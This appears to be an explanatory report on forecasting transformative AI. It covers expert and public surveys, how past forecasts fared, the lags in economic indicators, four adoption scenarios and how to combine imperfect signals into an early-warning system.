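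The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs the most systematic survey of expert opinion on AI. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), planned to last three years, questions computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers about once a month on topics including test scores, jobs, robots and security. The same questions go to about 60 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in past forecasting contests, and to about 1,400 members of the public.

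In its eighth round, in April and May 2026, the panel forecast its own verdict on AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it exists. They are to judge whether a commercial system can do two things:

- outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation;
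- do so for no more than five times what the human labor would cost.

The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster gave the same probability and a date of 2047. These are forecasts of when panelists would agree that AI had met the definition, which could come later than when it did. A panelist who expects AI to meet the definition in 2035, but thinks skeptical colleagues will take until 2042 to admit it, should answer 2042. The panel will have ended long before then, so someone would have to reconvene it.

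Another question in the same round comes closer to transformative AI. It uses a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver that ranks technologies by impact, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it a little less. Karnofsky's loose definition mentions the agricultural revolution, so that 35 percent is roughly the experts' probability of transformative AI by 2040.

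The tenth round, in June and July, covered economic growth. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 percent a year in 2050, up from about 2 percent now, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert saw a one-in-ten chance of growth reaching 10 percent or more. Davidson's threshold is three times that 10 percent rate.

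The economist Tom Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, finds such modest forecasts puzzling. If AI could do everything people do, including physical work through robots, output in standard economic models would soon roughly double every year. The institute's "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, is close to his definition of AGI. He is unsure how much of the disagreement is only about definitions. The difference between "most" tasks and all of them could explain much of it, because the work that AI can't do limits growth in models like the one by Korinek and colleagues.

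### Eighteen months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. An observer would have done well to assume that what those leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

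| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI assists 4% of work hours at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem in about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |
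| 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | Todd, who was more bullish than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd, well above the average of every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |

Todd's date for the mathematical problem refers to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert saw a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The panel's experts were less wrong than the researchers in the table.

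In the eighth round, in April 2026, panelists forecast the longest task that a model would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also underrated small gains on hard tests. A rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as big a step as one from 10 to 20, so models can do very badly on a test a year or two before they master it.

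Forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was close on most tests, including FrontierMath, where forecasters expected 40 percent and the best model scored 40.7. They were far off only on a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62 percent and the result was 82. Other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of explosive progress and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent.

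Todd's misses are also correlated. Almost all of them concern how fast AI models improve, so one surprise produced many errors. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

### An alarm that runs late

Observers cannot correct for late forecasts by a fixed amount, because the size of the error varies. The AI researchers' mathematics forecast missed by 28 years, while the panel's estimate of work hours missed by less than two percentage points. Nobody could have known in advance which forecast needed the larger correction. Forecasters may also overcorrect after a run of misses. Todd predicted that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, which now looks too high.

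The panel's forecasts can also conflict with trends its members know about. The median expert expected an 80 percent time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and gave even odds that it would reach 8 hours by 2030. That is little more than one doubling in over three years, while METR's estimates of the doubling time for the 50 percent horizon range from 3.6 to 7 months. Medians from separate questions need not fit together exactly, and some panelists may have expected METR to run out of tasks. Even so, a panel that expects progress to slow this much will keep forecasting distant dates until shortly before transformative AI arrives.

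Changes in the forecasts might give an earlier warning, but they have been small. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's scale, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Both surveys came before the famous proofs of the autumn, which may have moved the ratings further.

Sometimes even a perfect forecaster could not give a warning. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. Before every roll, the expected wait is 20 rolls, even when the next roll will be a 1. AGI would be like this if it depended on one unpredictable insight, but the steady trends in test scores suggest that it is at least somewhat more predictable.

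Forecasts are useful as a record of what people expected. Mogensen and Stockton report that Cotra values the panel because its members make specific predictions, explain the views behind them and can later see who was right. So far, AI has beaten forecasts on test scores and revenue but matched them on GDP and jobs, which means it is improving faster than expected without yet transforming the economy. A large forecasting error on hiring or work hours would be far more alarming than another on a mathematics test.

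AI may soon make such records cheaper and faster to keep. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on conventional questions, but that researchers still need to find out how well they do on less conventional ones. In September, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which AI models estimate the risk of catastrophe in close to real time (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). This removes most of the publication delay, but models that learned from human forecasts may repeat human errors.

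### What 10,980 Americans expect

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about when AI would be able to do various tasks as well as a skilled professional:

| Task | Already | By 2027 | By 2030 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write routine business emails and documents | 53% | 65% | 75% | 19% |
| Build a working software product | 24% | 38% | 58% | 27% |
| Run a small online business with no employees | 19% | 32% | 52% | 32% |
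| Make a Nobel-level scientific discovery | 12% | 22% | 39% | 40% |

One adult in eight thinks AI can already make a Nobel-level discovery, and four in ten think it never will. The public therefore disagrees about what AI can do now as well as about its future.

The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the survey's eight tasks by 2030 and people to use it for 40 percent of what it can do. In the model described earlier, the median answers produce results close to the substantial scenario, in which output grows by 5.4 percent a year. The model calculated growth from respondents' answers about tasks, time savings and job searches; respondents did not forecast it themselves. Their answers varied widely. About 30 percent expected AI to save no time on tasks that suit it, and 49 percent expected it to at least halve the time.

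The survey's median answers therefore imply faster growth in 2030 than the panel's experts expect in 2050 even with rapid AI progress. But the public in the institute's own panel was more cautious than the experts, expecting AI to complete eight-hour tasks reliably in 2037, while the experts said 2030. The public's answers probably differ between the surveys because of the questions, not because opinion changed. It is easier to imagine AI writing emails or running a shop than to forecast a technical benchmark, and the questions about familiar tasks produced bolder answers.

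### Declarations with money attached

A contract can require someone to decide whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people, and its board used to have the right to decide when the company had reached it. At the time, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, based on whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit depends on the business as well as the technology, so a less capable system could pass this test while a more capable one failed.

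In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft a fifth of its revenue, and was to do so until the panel verified AGI. At revenue of $50 billion a year, that is $10 billion a year. OpenAI would therefore have gained from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, which gave them reason to want different definitions of AGI. The announcement did not name the panel's members or describe the test they would apply.

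The clause appears to have lost most of its force. Under terms the companies announced in April 2026, OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a fixed total. With those payments no longer at stake, neither company has much reason to seek a verdict on whether AGI exists, so the absence of a declaration is almost no evidence either way.

### How the wording changes the verdict

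Small changes in a question can move a forecast by decades. Yudkowsky's essay cites a survey of 352 machine learning researchers, published in 2017, in which some forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast reached 50 percent after 44 years. Others made the same forecast for every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50 percent after 121 years. Readers of the essay pointed out that the second group had first estimated when several specific jobs would be automated, so they may have felt obliged to give a later date for all occupations.

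The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast what percentage of their fellow panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute at first reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But a panelist who is sure that 23 percent of colleagues will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23 percent chance that all of them will. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it corrected its wording after readers objected.

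Forecasting platforms try to avoid such arguments by writing rules in advance. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* lets people bet play money on a question from the expert panel. Bettors rated 10 to 15 percent the most likely range, with a probability of 16 percent. The answer will come from a future edition of a St. Louis Fed study, or from "a similar study" chosen by a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute appoints.

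The outcome of the bet could depend on which studies the panel counts as similar. Todd's figure for the end of 2025 is 5.7 percent of work hours, while Korinek and colleagues estimated that firms used AI for about 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. The first figure counts hours in which people had help from AI, and the second counts the work they did with it. If both grew fivefold by 2030, the first would be 28.5 percent and the second 7 percent. Someone who predicted the growth of AI correctly could therefore lose the bet if the panel picked the other kind of study.

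## Which indicators would move first and where they would disagree

Two studies of AI use can disagree because they count different things, and indicators can also disagree because they cover different dates. The unemployment rate published on December 4, 2026 is for November 2026, while the newest total factor productivity figures for individual manufacturing industries are for 2023. Comparing the two means comparing an economy that had AI agents with one that had barely begun using ChatGPT.

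### How late each indicator runs

In the table below, the effect delay starts on the day that some company first has AI able to set off a transformation.

| Indicator | Effect delay | Publication delay | Detection delay | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of research inside an AI company | Days to months | No schedule | Several readings, perhaps a year | Staff and invited assessors |
| Chips and data centers | Up to two years early | Weeks to a quarter | Indefinite, since a boom looks the same | Suppliers and grid operators, then anyone |
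| Capability tests | None | One or two weeks after release, longer if the company holds the model back | Two or three releases | Anyone, once the model is public |
| Weaknesses in ciphers | Months | Days to never | None, if outsiders can check | AI companies and security agencies |
| AI companies' revenue | Months | Weeks to months | Two or three quarters | The companies, then investors |
| Real interest rates | Possibly early | Seconds | Years, unless rates jump | Anyone |
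| Hiring of young office workers | Months to years | A few weeks | One to two years | ADP and its research partners, then anyone |
| Unemployment | A year or more | About three weeks | Months, if the rise is large | Anyone |
| Labor productivity | A year to decades | Five weeks | About a year for a doubling | Anyone |
| Total factor productivity | A year to decades | 11 weeks to 30 months | Up to two years | Anyone |

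The effect delays in the table are rough judgments, and people disagree about the last two by decades. No indicator in the table is at once early, public and hard to explain away. The pace of research would probably move first, but only a few people can measure it. Interest rates are public and respond instantly, but they move for many reasons unrelated to AI. Capability tests come closest to meeting all three conditions, though they measure what a model can do, not how people use it.

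### The official calendar

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, produce most of the official figures and announce their release dates in advance. The dates below come from the BLS calendar, BLS's *News Releases* and BEA's *Release Schedule*.

| Figure | Period | Release date | Wait after the period ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and unemployment | November 2026 | December 4, 2026 | 4 days |
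| GDP, first estimate | July–September 2026 | October 29, 2026 | 4 weeks |
| Job openings | October 2026 | December 1, 2026 | 4 weeks |
| Labor productivity, first estimate | July–September 2026 | November 5, 2026 | 5 weeks |
| Corporate profits | July–September 2026 | November 25, 2026 | 8 weeks |
| Total factor productivity, all private business outside farming | 2025 | March 19, 2026 | 11 weeks |
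| GDP by industry | July–September 2026 | December 23, 2026 | 12 weeks |
| County employment and wages | April–June 2026 | December 2, 2026 | 5 months |
| Total factor productivity, major industries | 2025 | November 20, 2026 | Almost 11 months |
| Total factor productivity, detailed manufacturing industries | 2023 | June 24, 2026 | Almost 30 months |

(The jobs surveys cover the middle of the month, so the real wait is about three weeks.)

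More detailed productivity figures take longer to publish, which is a problem because AI would probably transform a few industries before the rest. If industries that make up 3 percent of output became 20 percent more productive in a year, national productivity growth would rise by only 0.6 points. Total factor productivity growth fell by more than that between 2024 and 2025, from 1.5 percent to 0.8 percent. The figures for each industry would show the change clearly, but if it happened in 2027, they would not appear until about November 2028.

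Published figures also change, and corrections can introduce errors. In March 2026, BLS revised the 2024 industry figures it had released three months earlier (*Revised Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries*, 2026). The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* estimates that trend US productivity growth has risen from under 2 percent in 2009–2019 to 2.5 percent, but warns that BLS may have undercounted workers. BLS corrects its payroll survey against state unemployment insurance records, which leave out unauthorized immigrants. If those records missed more people in 2024 and 2025, the correction removed workers whose output was still counted, making productivity look higher than it was. Newsquawk reports that the next such correction becomes final in February 2027.

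Official statistics can be delayed or never collected. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, BEA (2025) canceled its first estimate of third-quarter GDP, so the public waited 12 weeks for a figure instead of four. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not collect unemployment data for October 2025 and cannot collect it retroactively.

### Four ways the next two years could go

Suppose that one of four stories begins on January 1, 2027.

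In a *hidden acceleration*, a company's AI starts to speed up the company's research, and the company keeps its best models in-house. Its staff notice within months. Side effects appear next, such as the company rationing service to customers as it moves chips to research, or privately warning the government about what a model has found. Public test scores move only when the company releases a model. If it improved at three times the normal 14 points a year on the Epoch index and released nothing for nine months, its next model would score about 31 points above its last one. Competitors improving at the normal pace would have gained about 10. Economic statistics could stay ordinary throughout 2027, and the company's revenue might stall.

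*Fast adoption* across office work would show up first among customers, with AI revenue and the hours of work that people hand to AI climbing in the first half of 2027. Employers would stop replacing junior staff who left, then experienced staff, and dismissals would rise last. Labor productivity would stand out in early 2028 at the earliest, and total factor productivity about six weeks later. Pay and unemployment could move in either order.

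If AI is strong but *adoption is slow*, AI keeps passing tests, producing proofs and breaking ciphers while the economic figures hardly change. Revenue grows, but less each year. Junior hiring stays weak, but the weakness doesn't spread to older workers. Measured productivity might dip at first, as in the J-curve, and any clear rise would come in the 2030s or later.

In an *empty boom*, share prices rise first, followed by chip orders and requests for grid connections, then construction jobs, GDP and electricity demand. Labor productivity rises a little because workers have more equipment. Then customers' spending fails to catch up with the investment, chip rental prices and share prices fall, and building stops.

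| Observation, 2027–2028 | Hidden acceleration | Fast adoption | Slow adoption | Empty boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | Quiet, then a jump | Steady gains | Steady gains | Gains mostly on checkable tasks |
| Work done with AI | Flat | Up several-fold | Up slowly | Up, then flat |
| Rent of a given chip | Up | Up | Little change | Down |
| Experienced people in office jobs | No change | Down | No change | No change |
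| Labor productivity growth | No change | Up | Little change | Up a little |
| Total factor productivity growth | No change | Up | Little change | No change |
| Data center spending in the first year | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| Local electricity demand in the first year | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| Unemployment in the first year | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Layoffs that companies blame on AI | Some | Some | Some | Some |

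The last four observations, which are among those newspapers report most often, would look the same in every scenario. Each of the others would distinguish some scenarios but not all of them. A statistician tracking the economy could not tell a hidden acceleration from slow adoption, because neither changes the economy, and someone who watched only public test scores could not tell fast adoption from slow.

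Fast adoption and an empty boom are the easiest pair to confuse in official data because both raise labor productivity. Total factor productivity would distinguish them, since it leaves out the effect of extra equipment. Chip rents would distinguish them sooner, because a glut would push rents down.

### Late 2026, line by line

| Reading | Fits | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research about twice as fast as before; Google's no faster | All but an empty boom | Empty boom, weakly |
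| Time horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Fast or slow adoption | Empty boom |
| No model met Epoch's standard for its own staff's work | Slow adoption, empty boom | Fast adoption |
| Undisclosed weaknesses in ciphers | All but an empty boom | Empty boom |
| Chip sales growing 2.5-fold a year | All four | None |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue up 48% in a quarter | Fast or slow adoption | Empty boom, weakly |
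| Chip shares down by a quarter in two months | Empty boom | Fast adoption, weakly |
| Real interest rate high but within its usual range | All four | None |
| Young people's jobs in exposed occupations 19% short; experienced workers unaffected | Early fast adoption, slow adoption | Advanced fast adoption |
| Unemployment at 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier | All four | Advanced fast adoption |
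| Labor productivity up 2.1% over the year | All four | Advanced fast adoption |
| Total factor productivity up 0.8% in 2025 | All four | None, because it is too old |

Slow adoption could explain every indicator except the fall in chip shares, which could be the result of overbuilding. Slow adoption and overbuilding can happen together, as they did in the telecom boom. Capability results are evidence that the boom isn't baseless, but they don't show that investors have the timing right.

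A hidden acceleration is the hardest to judge because its main sign is that outsiders see nothing. METR's visit makes a completely secret acceleration at Anthropic less likely, at least up to October, but provides no evidence about other companies.

If fast adoption has begun, it clearly has not gone far. Its first year would look almost exactly like slow adoption, so the two main explanations for the lack of visible change are that adoption is slow and that fast adoption has only recently begun.

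### The data may simply be late

The newest total factor productivity figure covers 2025, and the latest official count of jobs by occupation is from May of that year, when AI models' time horizons were far shorter. These statistics don't reflect the models that worry people now, because nobody was using them then. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab started its indicators project for a similar reason, arguing that AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to understand its economic effects.

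Publication lag explains the productivity figures well. It is a weaker explanation for payroll records and unemployment, which arrive within weeks and still show experienced office workers keeping their jobs. For those figures, the delay must be in AI's effect on jobs. Companies have had models with 27-hour horizons for only a few months, so a delay of a year or two would be unsurprising. Anyone who argues this accepts that adoption takes time, and the remaining dispute is over how long it takes.

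### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They use "normal" to include major technologies such as electricity, and they think AI, like electricity, has to pass through several stages before it changes an economy. Researchers develop methods, companies turn them into products, people learn to use them, and organizations and laws change to fit. Each stage can only happen so fast, and better models remove only the limits on the early ones.

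Reliability is one of those limits. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July, Narayanan (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can be 70 percent accurate. It might succeed on the same 70 tasks out of 100 every time, so a company can hand those over. Or it might fail unpredictably on any of the 100, so someone has to check them all. Both agents get the same benchmark score. Narayanan's team measured consistency and related qualities separately from accuracy, for models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

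The parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up also limit how much faster people can work. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the engineer can take responsibility for. AI speeds up the writing, which was perhaps a third of the work. If writing took no time at all, engineers would be at most 1.5 times as fast, unless faster coding also changed what they chose to do.

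On this view, capability signals mislead because they come from the part of the work that is easiest to score. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, argues that the easier a task is to benchmark, the less it resembles professional work. Usage figures can mislead too, because people can have access to a tool without reorganizing their work around it. RAND cited ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months as a reason to expect fast adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the total had reached only about 200 million a year later. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on a given day.

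In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. That part of the argument now looks weaker, because the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture followed in October and used a new construction. He could answer that he had expected AI to do best in mathematics, where results can be checked. His group's test supports him on work that is harder to check. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading agents produced.

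Cunningham offers the best objection to the claim that adoption must take decades. Suppose AI can do everything people do, so the economy's potential output doubles every year. Suppose also that actual output closes only 3.5 percent of the gap each year, a rate at which closing half of a fixed gap would take 20 years. Output still grows by 3.5 percent in the first year, 10 percent in the second and 21 percent in the third, and it almost triples by the fifth. Growth speeds up because the gap widens so quickly that 3.5 percent of it becomes a large addition to output.

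But the result depends on the doubling. If AI instead raised potential output by 10 percent a year, the same slow adoption would add about 0.4 points to growth in the first year and 1.1 in the third, which an observer could easily miss. Slow adoption can therefore keep AI that is very good at many things from standing out in growth figures, though AI that does everything would show up before long. Narayanan and Cunningham disagree about whether such AI is close.

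### What each side expects in 2027 and 2028

If the data are late, they should catch up. On Korinek and colleagues' extreme path, the productivity gain from AI is nearly 2 points in 2027 and averages about 5 points a year over 2028 and 2029. Revenue would keep multiplying, and the shortfall in exposed jobs would reach people in their forties. Milder paths would still look ordinary at the end of 2027. Forecasts for the technology itself vary even more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that they might not.

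Narayanan and Kapoor said that 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025". That would mean labor productivity growing by about 2 percent a year and, barring a recession, unemployment between 4 and 5 percent. They give no forecast for 2028, but Narayanan's estimate of a couple of decades implies that it would look similar. They would expect this even if a company announced AI that had built its own successor, because clinical trials, regulation and changes in customers' habits would be no faster. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if that happens, and that any error would probably affect their whole forecast.

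An ordinary 2027 would fit their view but wouldn't establish it, because after one year a two-year delay looks the same as a 20-year delay. An extraordinary 2027 would be much stronger evidence against it. If BLS keeps to its usual calendar, it will publish labor productivity for the last quarter of 2027 in early February 2028 and total factor productivity for the year in March. If the February figure is spectacular and the March figure is ordinary, the most likely explanation is that companies invested heavily in computers.

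## Combining the indicators into a warning system

The two productivity figures are useful together because they respond differently to an investment boom. Share prices and chip orders are a weaker pair because the same boom raises both. Observers who count every rising series as independent evidence will be far too confident that transformative AI has arrived.

### Three signals or one

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the transformation is under way, then sees three signals. As before, each signal appears 60 percent of the time if it is under way and 20 percent of the time if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the signals are independent, the ratios multiply to 27, and odds of 1 to 9 become 27 to 9, a probability of 75 percent. In 1,000 similar situations, all three signals would appear in 21.6 of the 100 with a transformation (100 × 0.6³) and in 7.2 of the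 900 without one (900 × 0.2³).

Now suppose the signals are rising chipmaker share prices, rising chip orders and more hiring at data center sites, and that investor enthusiasm causes all three, so they appear together or not at all. Seeing all three is then no more informative than seeing one, which by the earlier calculation raises the belief only to 25 percent.

Two signals are independent in the relevant sense if, once someone knows whether the transformation is under way, seeing one doesn't change the chance of seeing the other. When that fails, the observer has to recalculate the second signal's ratio for cases where the first has already appeared:

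P(second signal, given the first and a transformation) / P(second signal, given the first and no transformation).

Most real pairs fall between the two extremes. If the second signal's ratio is 1.5 given the first, and the third's is 1.2 given the first two, the combined ratio is 5.4 and the belief reaches about 38 percent.

Replacing an indicator that shares a cause with the others can help an observer more than adding another of the same kind. Swapping the hiring signal for one with a separate cause would give a total ratio of 9 and a belief of 50 percent. Before adding an indicator, it helps to ask what ordinary event would move both it and the indicators already on the list. An investment boom explains many of the usual signals, but it would not put experienced office workers out of work. A recession would, but it would also reduce AI companies' revenue. Rising AI revenue, falling employment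 of experienced office workers and rising total factor productivity would be hard to explain together unless AI were doing much more of the work.

Different indicators can also rely on the same organization. METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate the company's research speed, and Anthropic also provided the usage data that best connects the shortfall of young workers to AI. METR also measures time horizons and is one of OpenAI's outside assessors. An error at either organization could affect several indicators that look unrelated.

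Repeated measurements of the same thing, such as the several surveys of AI use at work, reduce noise, but they still count as one signal even when they agree.

### Two ways to call a recession

Economists have combined imperfect indicators for decades to decide when recessions begin. In the United States, a committee of academics at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private nonprofit, sets the official dates. It looks at jobs, income, spending and production, and considers how deep, widespread and long-lasting the decline is. It has no fixed formula and waits until the data leave little doubt before announcing a date.

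The committee that dates US recessions is authoritative but slow. On December 1, 2008, eleven weeks after the bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, it announced that a recession had begun in December 2007. It then took 15 months to announce that the recession had ended. A similar committee for transformative AI would be useful to historians, but governments would have to act before it reported.

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a much faster method in 2019. The Sahm rule signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. The Wikipedia article *Sahm rule* lists a signal one to four months after the start of each of the six recessions since 1980. The rule would have signaled the recession that started in December 2007 about nine months before the committee announced it.

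This record overstates the rule's reliability, because Sahm chose the half-point threshold after five of the six recessions. The rule has been tested twice since then. In 2020, unemployment reached 14.8 percent, so any sensible rule would have detected the recession. In August 2024, the rule signaled a recession when the three-month average of unemployment was 4.13 percent, 0.53 points above its low of 3.60. According to DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained*, the committee had not declared a recession for 2024 or 2025 by April 2026.

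Daniel (2024) reports in *This recession indicator is flashing red* that Sahm doubted the signal the day it appeared. *Thinking About the Sahm Rule* (2024) quotes her earlier warning, from late 2023, that the rule might be less accurate than usual because so many people were entering the labor force. Fortune (2024) reports that she thought immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic were making the job market look weaker than it was.

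Suppose 160 million people are in the labor force and 5.8 million of them are unemployed, a rate of 3.6 percent. Two million more people start looking for work, and half have found jobs by the next survey. Unemployment is now 6.8 million out of 162 million, or 4.2 percent. The rise is large enough to trigger the rule if it lasts, although nobody has lost a job and employment has grown by a million.

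The rule failed because an unfamiliar cause moved its only indicator. This is a serious problem for any AI warning system, since almost everything about a transformation would be unfamiliar. Checking layoffs as well would have helped, because they stayed low throughout 2024. A rule for AI should name in advance both the indicator that triggers it and a second one that must also signal the change.

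### Lists written before the crisis

Intelligence agencies face a harder version of this problem, because an enemy tries to hide its preparations. Cynthia Grabo, a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, wrote the standard handbook on warning of attack, later published as *Anticipating Surprise*. She recommended that analysts list, in peacetime, the steps a country would have to take before going to war. She called each step an *indicator*, and evidence that a country was taking it an *indication*. Writing the list in advance stops analysts from deciding what matters after they have formed an opinion.

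Grabo thought analysts had to weigh the indications rather than just count them. A few steps that a country would hardly take except to prepare for war can outweigh many that also fit a military exercise. In January 2022, for example, US officials said that Russia had moved blood supplies toward Ukraine. Donated red cells keep for only about six weeks, so an army has little reason to send them to an exercise. Tanks near the border were much weaker evidence, since Russia had moved tanks there the year before and then withdrawn some of them.

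The equivalent of blood supplies for AI is a costly action that a company would be unlikely to take unless its private results were real. Anthropic and OpenAI took one when they moved the deadlines for replacing their own cryptography several years earlier. Others might include withholding a finished model while competitors catch up, or cutting off paying customers to free chips for research. An observer could list such actions now and give each a rough likelihood ratio.

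The weakness of this method is the lack of precedents. Cold War analysts could study earlier mobilizations, such as the one before the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, but nobody has seen a company automate its research. Even for wars, the record is thin. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) found that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical crises, partly because they are rare and nobody has collected data on them systematically. People still have to do the work. They are slow and can overlook a source they don't know exists, but others can follow their reasoning and trace a mistake to the person who made it.

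A list of indicators is also useless unless someone reads the results and can act on them. Grabo insisted that a warning does not exist until the policymaker has received it and knows it is a warning. A former head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, makes the same point in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). Before the September 11 attacks, a memo had flagged suspicious flight-school students and the government knew that two Al Qaeda operatives had entered the country, but nobody connected these facts in time.

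The article proposes a weekly council of technical leaders from AI companies and senior intelligence officials, who would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities and identify the most dangerous plausible explanation. A classified assessment of the evidence for and against that explanation would go to one White House official, who could order more tests or convene an emergency response.

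The examples in the article, which also include the Challenger explosion and the Fukushima meltdown, are all disasters that someone had warned about. They don't show how many similar warnings proved wrong, so they can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate. A council that looks every week for the most dangerous explanation will often find one that is wrong. That is acceptable if the council usually responds by running another test, but much less so if it usually declares an emergency.

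### Several views of one epidemic

Public health agencies combine sources that fail in different ways. For influenza, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) follows doctors' reports of flu-like illness, laboratory tests, hospital admissions and death certificates. Deaths are hard to miscount but come weeks after infection. Doctors' reports arrive within days but include other illnesses. Since the COVID-19 pandemic, the agency has also tested sewage, which can reveal an outbreak before people see a doctor. When people began testing themselves for COVID at home, official case counts fell far below the real number, but sewage readings still tracked infections.

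Google Flu Trends was a warning system that relied on one fast source. From 2008, it estimated flu levels from people's Google searches, with a delay of about a day. In the winter of 2012–13, it estimated roughly twice as many flu-like doctor visits as the CDC recorded. News coverage of a bad season had probably led healthy people to search for symptoms. Announced layoffs that companies blame on AI and public counts of AI incidents have the same fault, because both grow when AI is in the news.

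Sewage testing is useful for tracking disease because it doesn't depend on anyone's decision to report. For AI, payroll records and satellite images of data centers come closest to this. Company announcements and surveys are more like doctors' reports, since they depend on people choosing to provide information.

Flu returns every winter, so epidemiologists can check each source against dozens of past seasons to learn how early and how reliably it signals an outbreak. The CDC sets its threshold for flu-like illness at the average of recent quiet weeks plus two standard deviations. An AI warning system could use quiet years in the same way, but there are no past arrivals of transformative AI to test its indicators against.

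### Asking experts what is missing

Expert judgment about which advances depend on which others can substitute for past cases. The chapter *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone 2024, first published in 2021) describes how to collect it in three steps.

First, researchers choose an event to warn about and ask experts what stands in its way. The questions should stay within each expert's work. A machine learning researcher can say what current methods fail to do, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines lack, but neither has special knowledge of when human-level AI will arrive. Overcoming each limitation then becomes a milestone. Second, the experts draw a map in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. They argue over it and vote if they cannot agree. Third, they look for milestones that have many outgoing arrows or lie on the only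 path to something important. These are called *canaries*, after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air.

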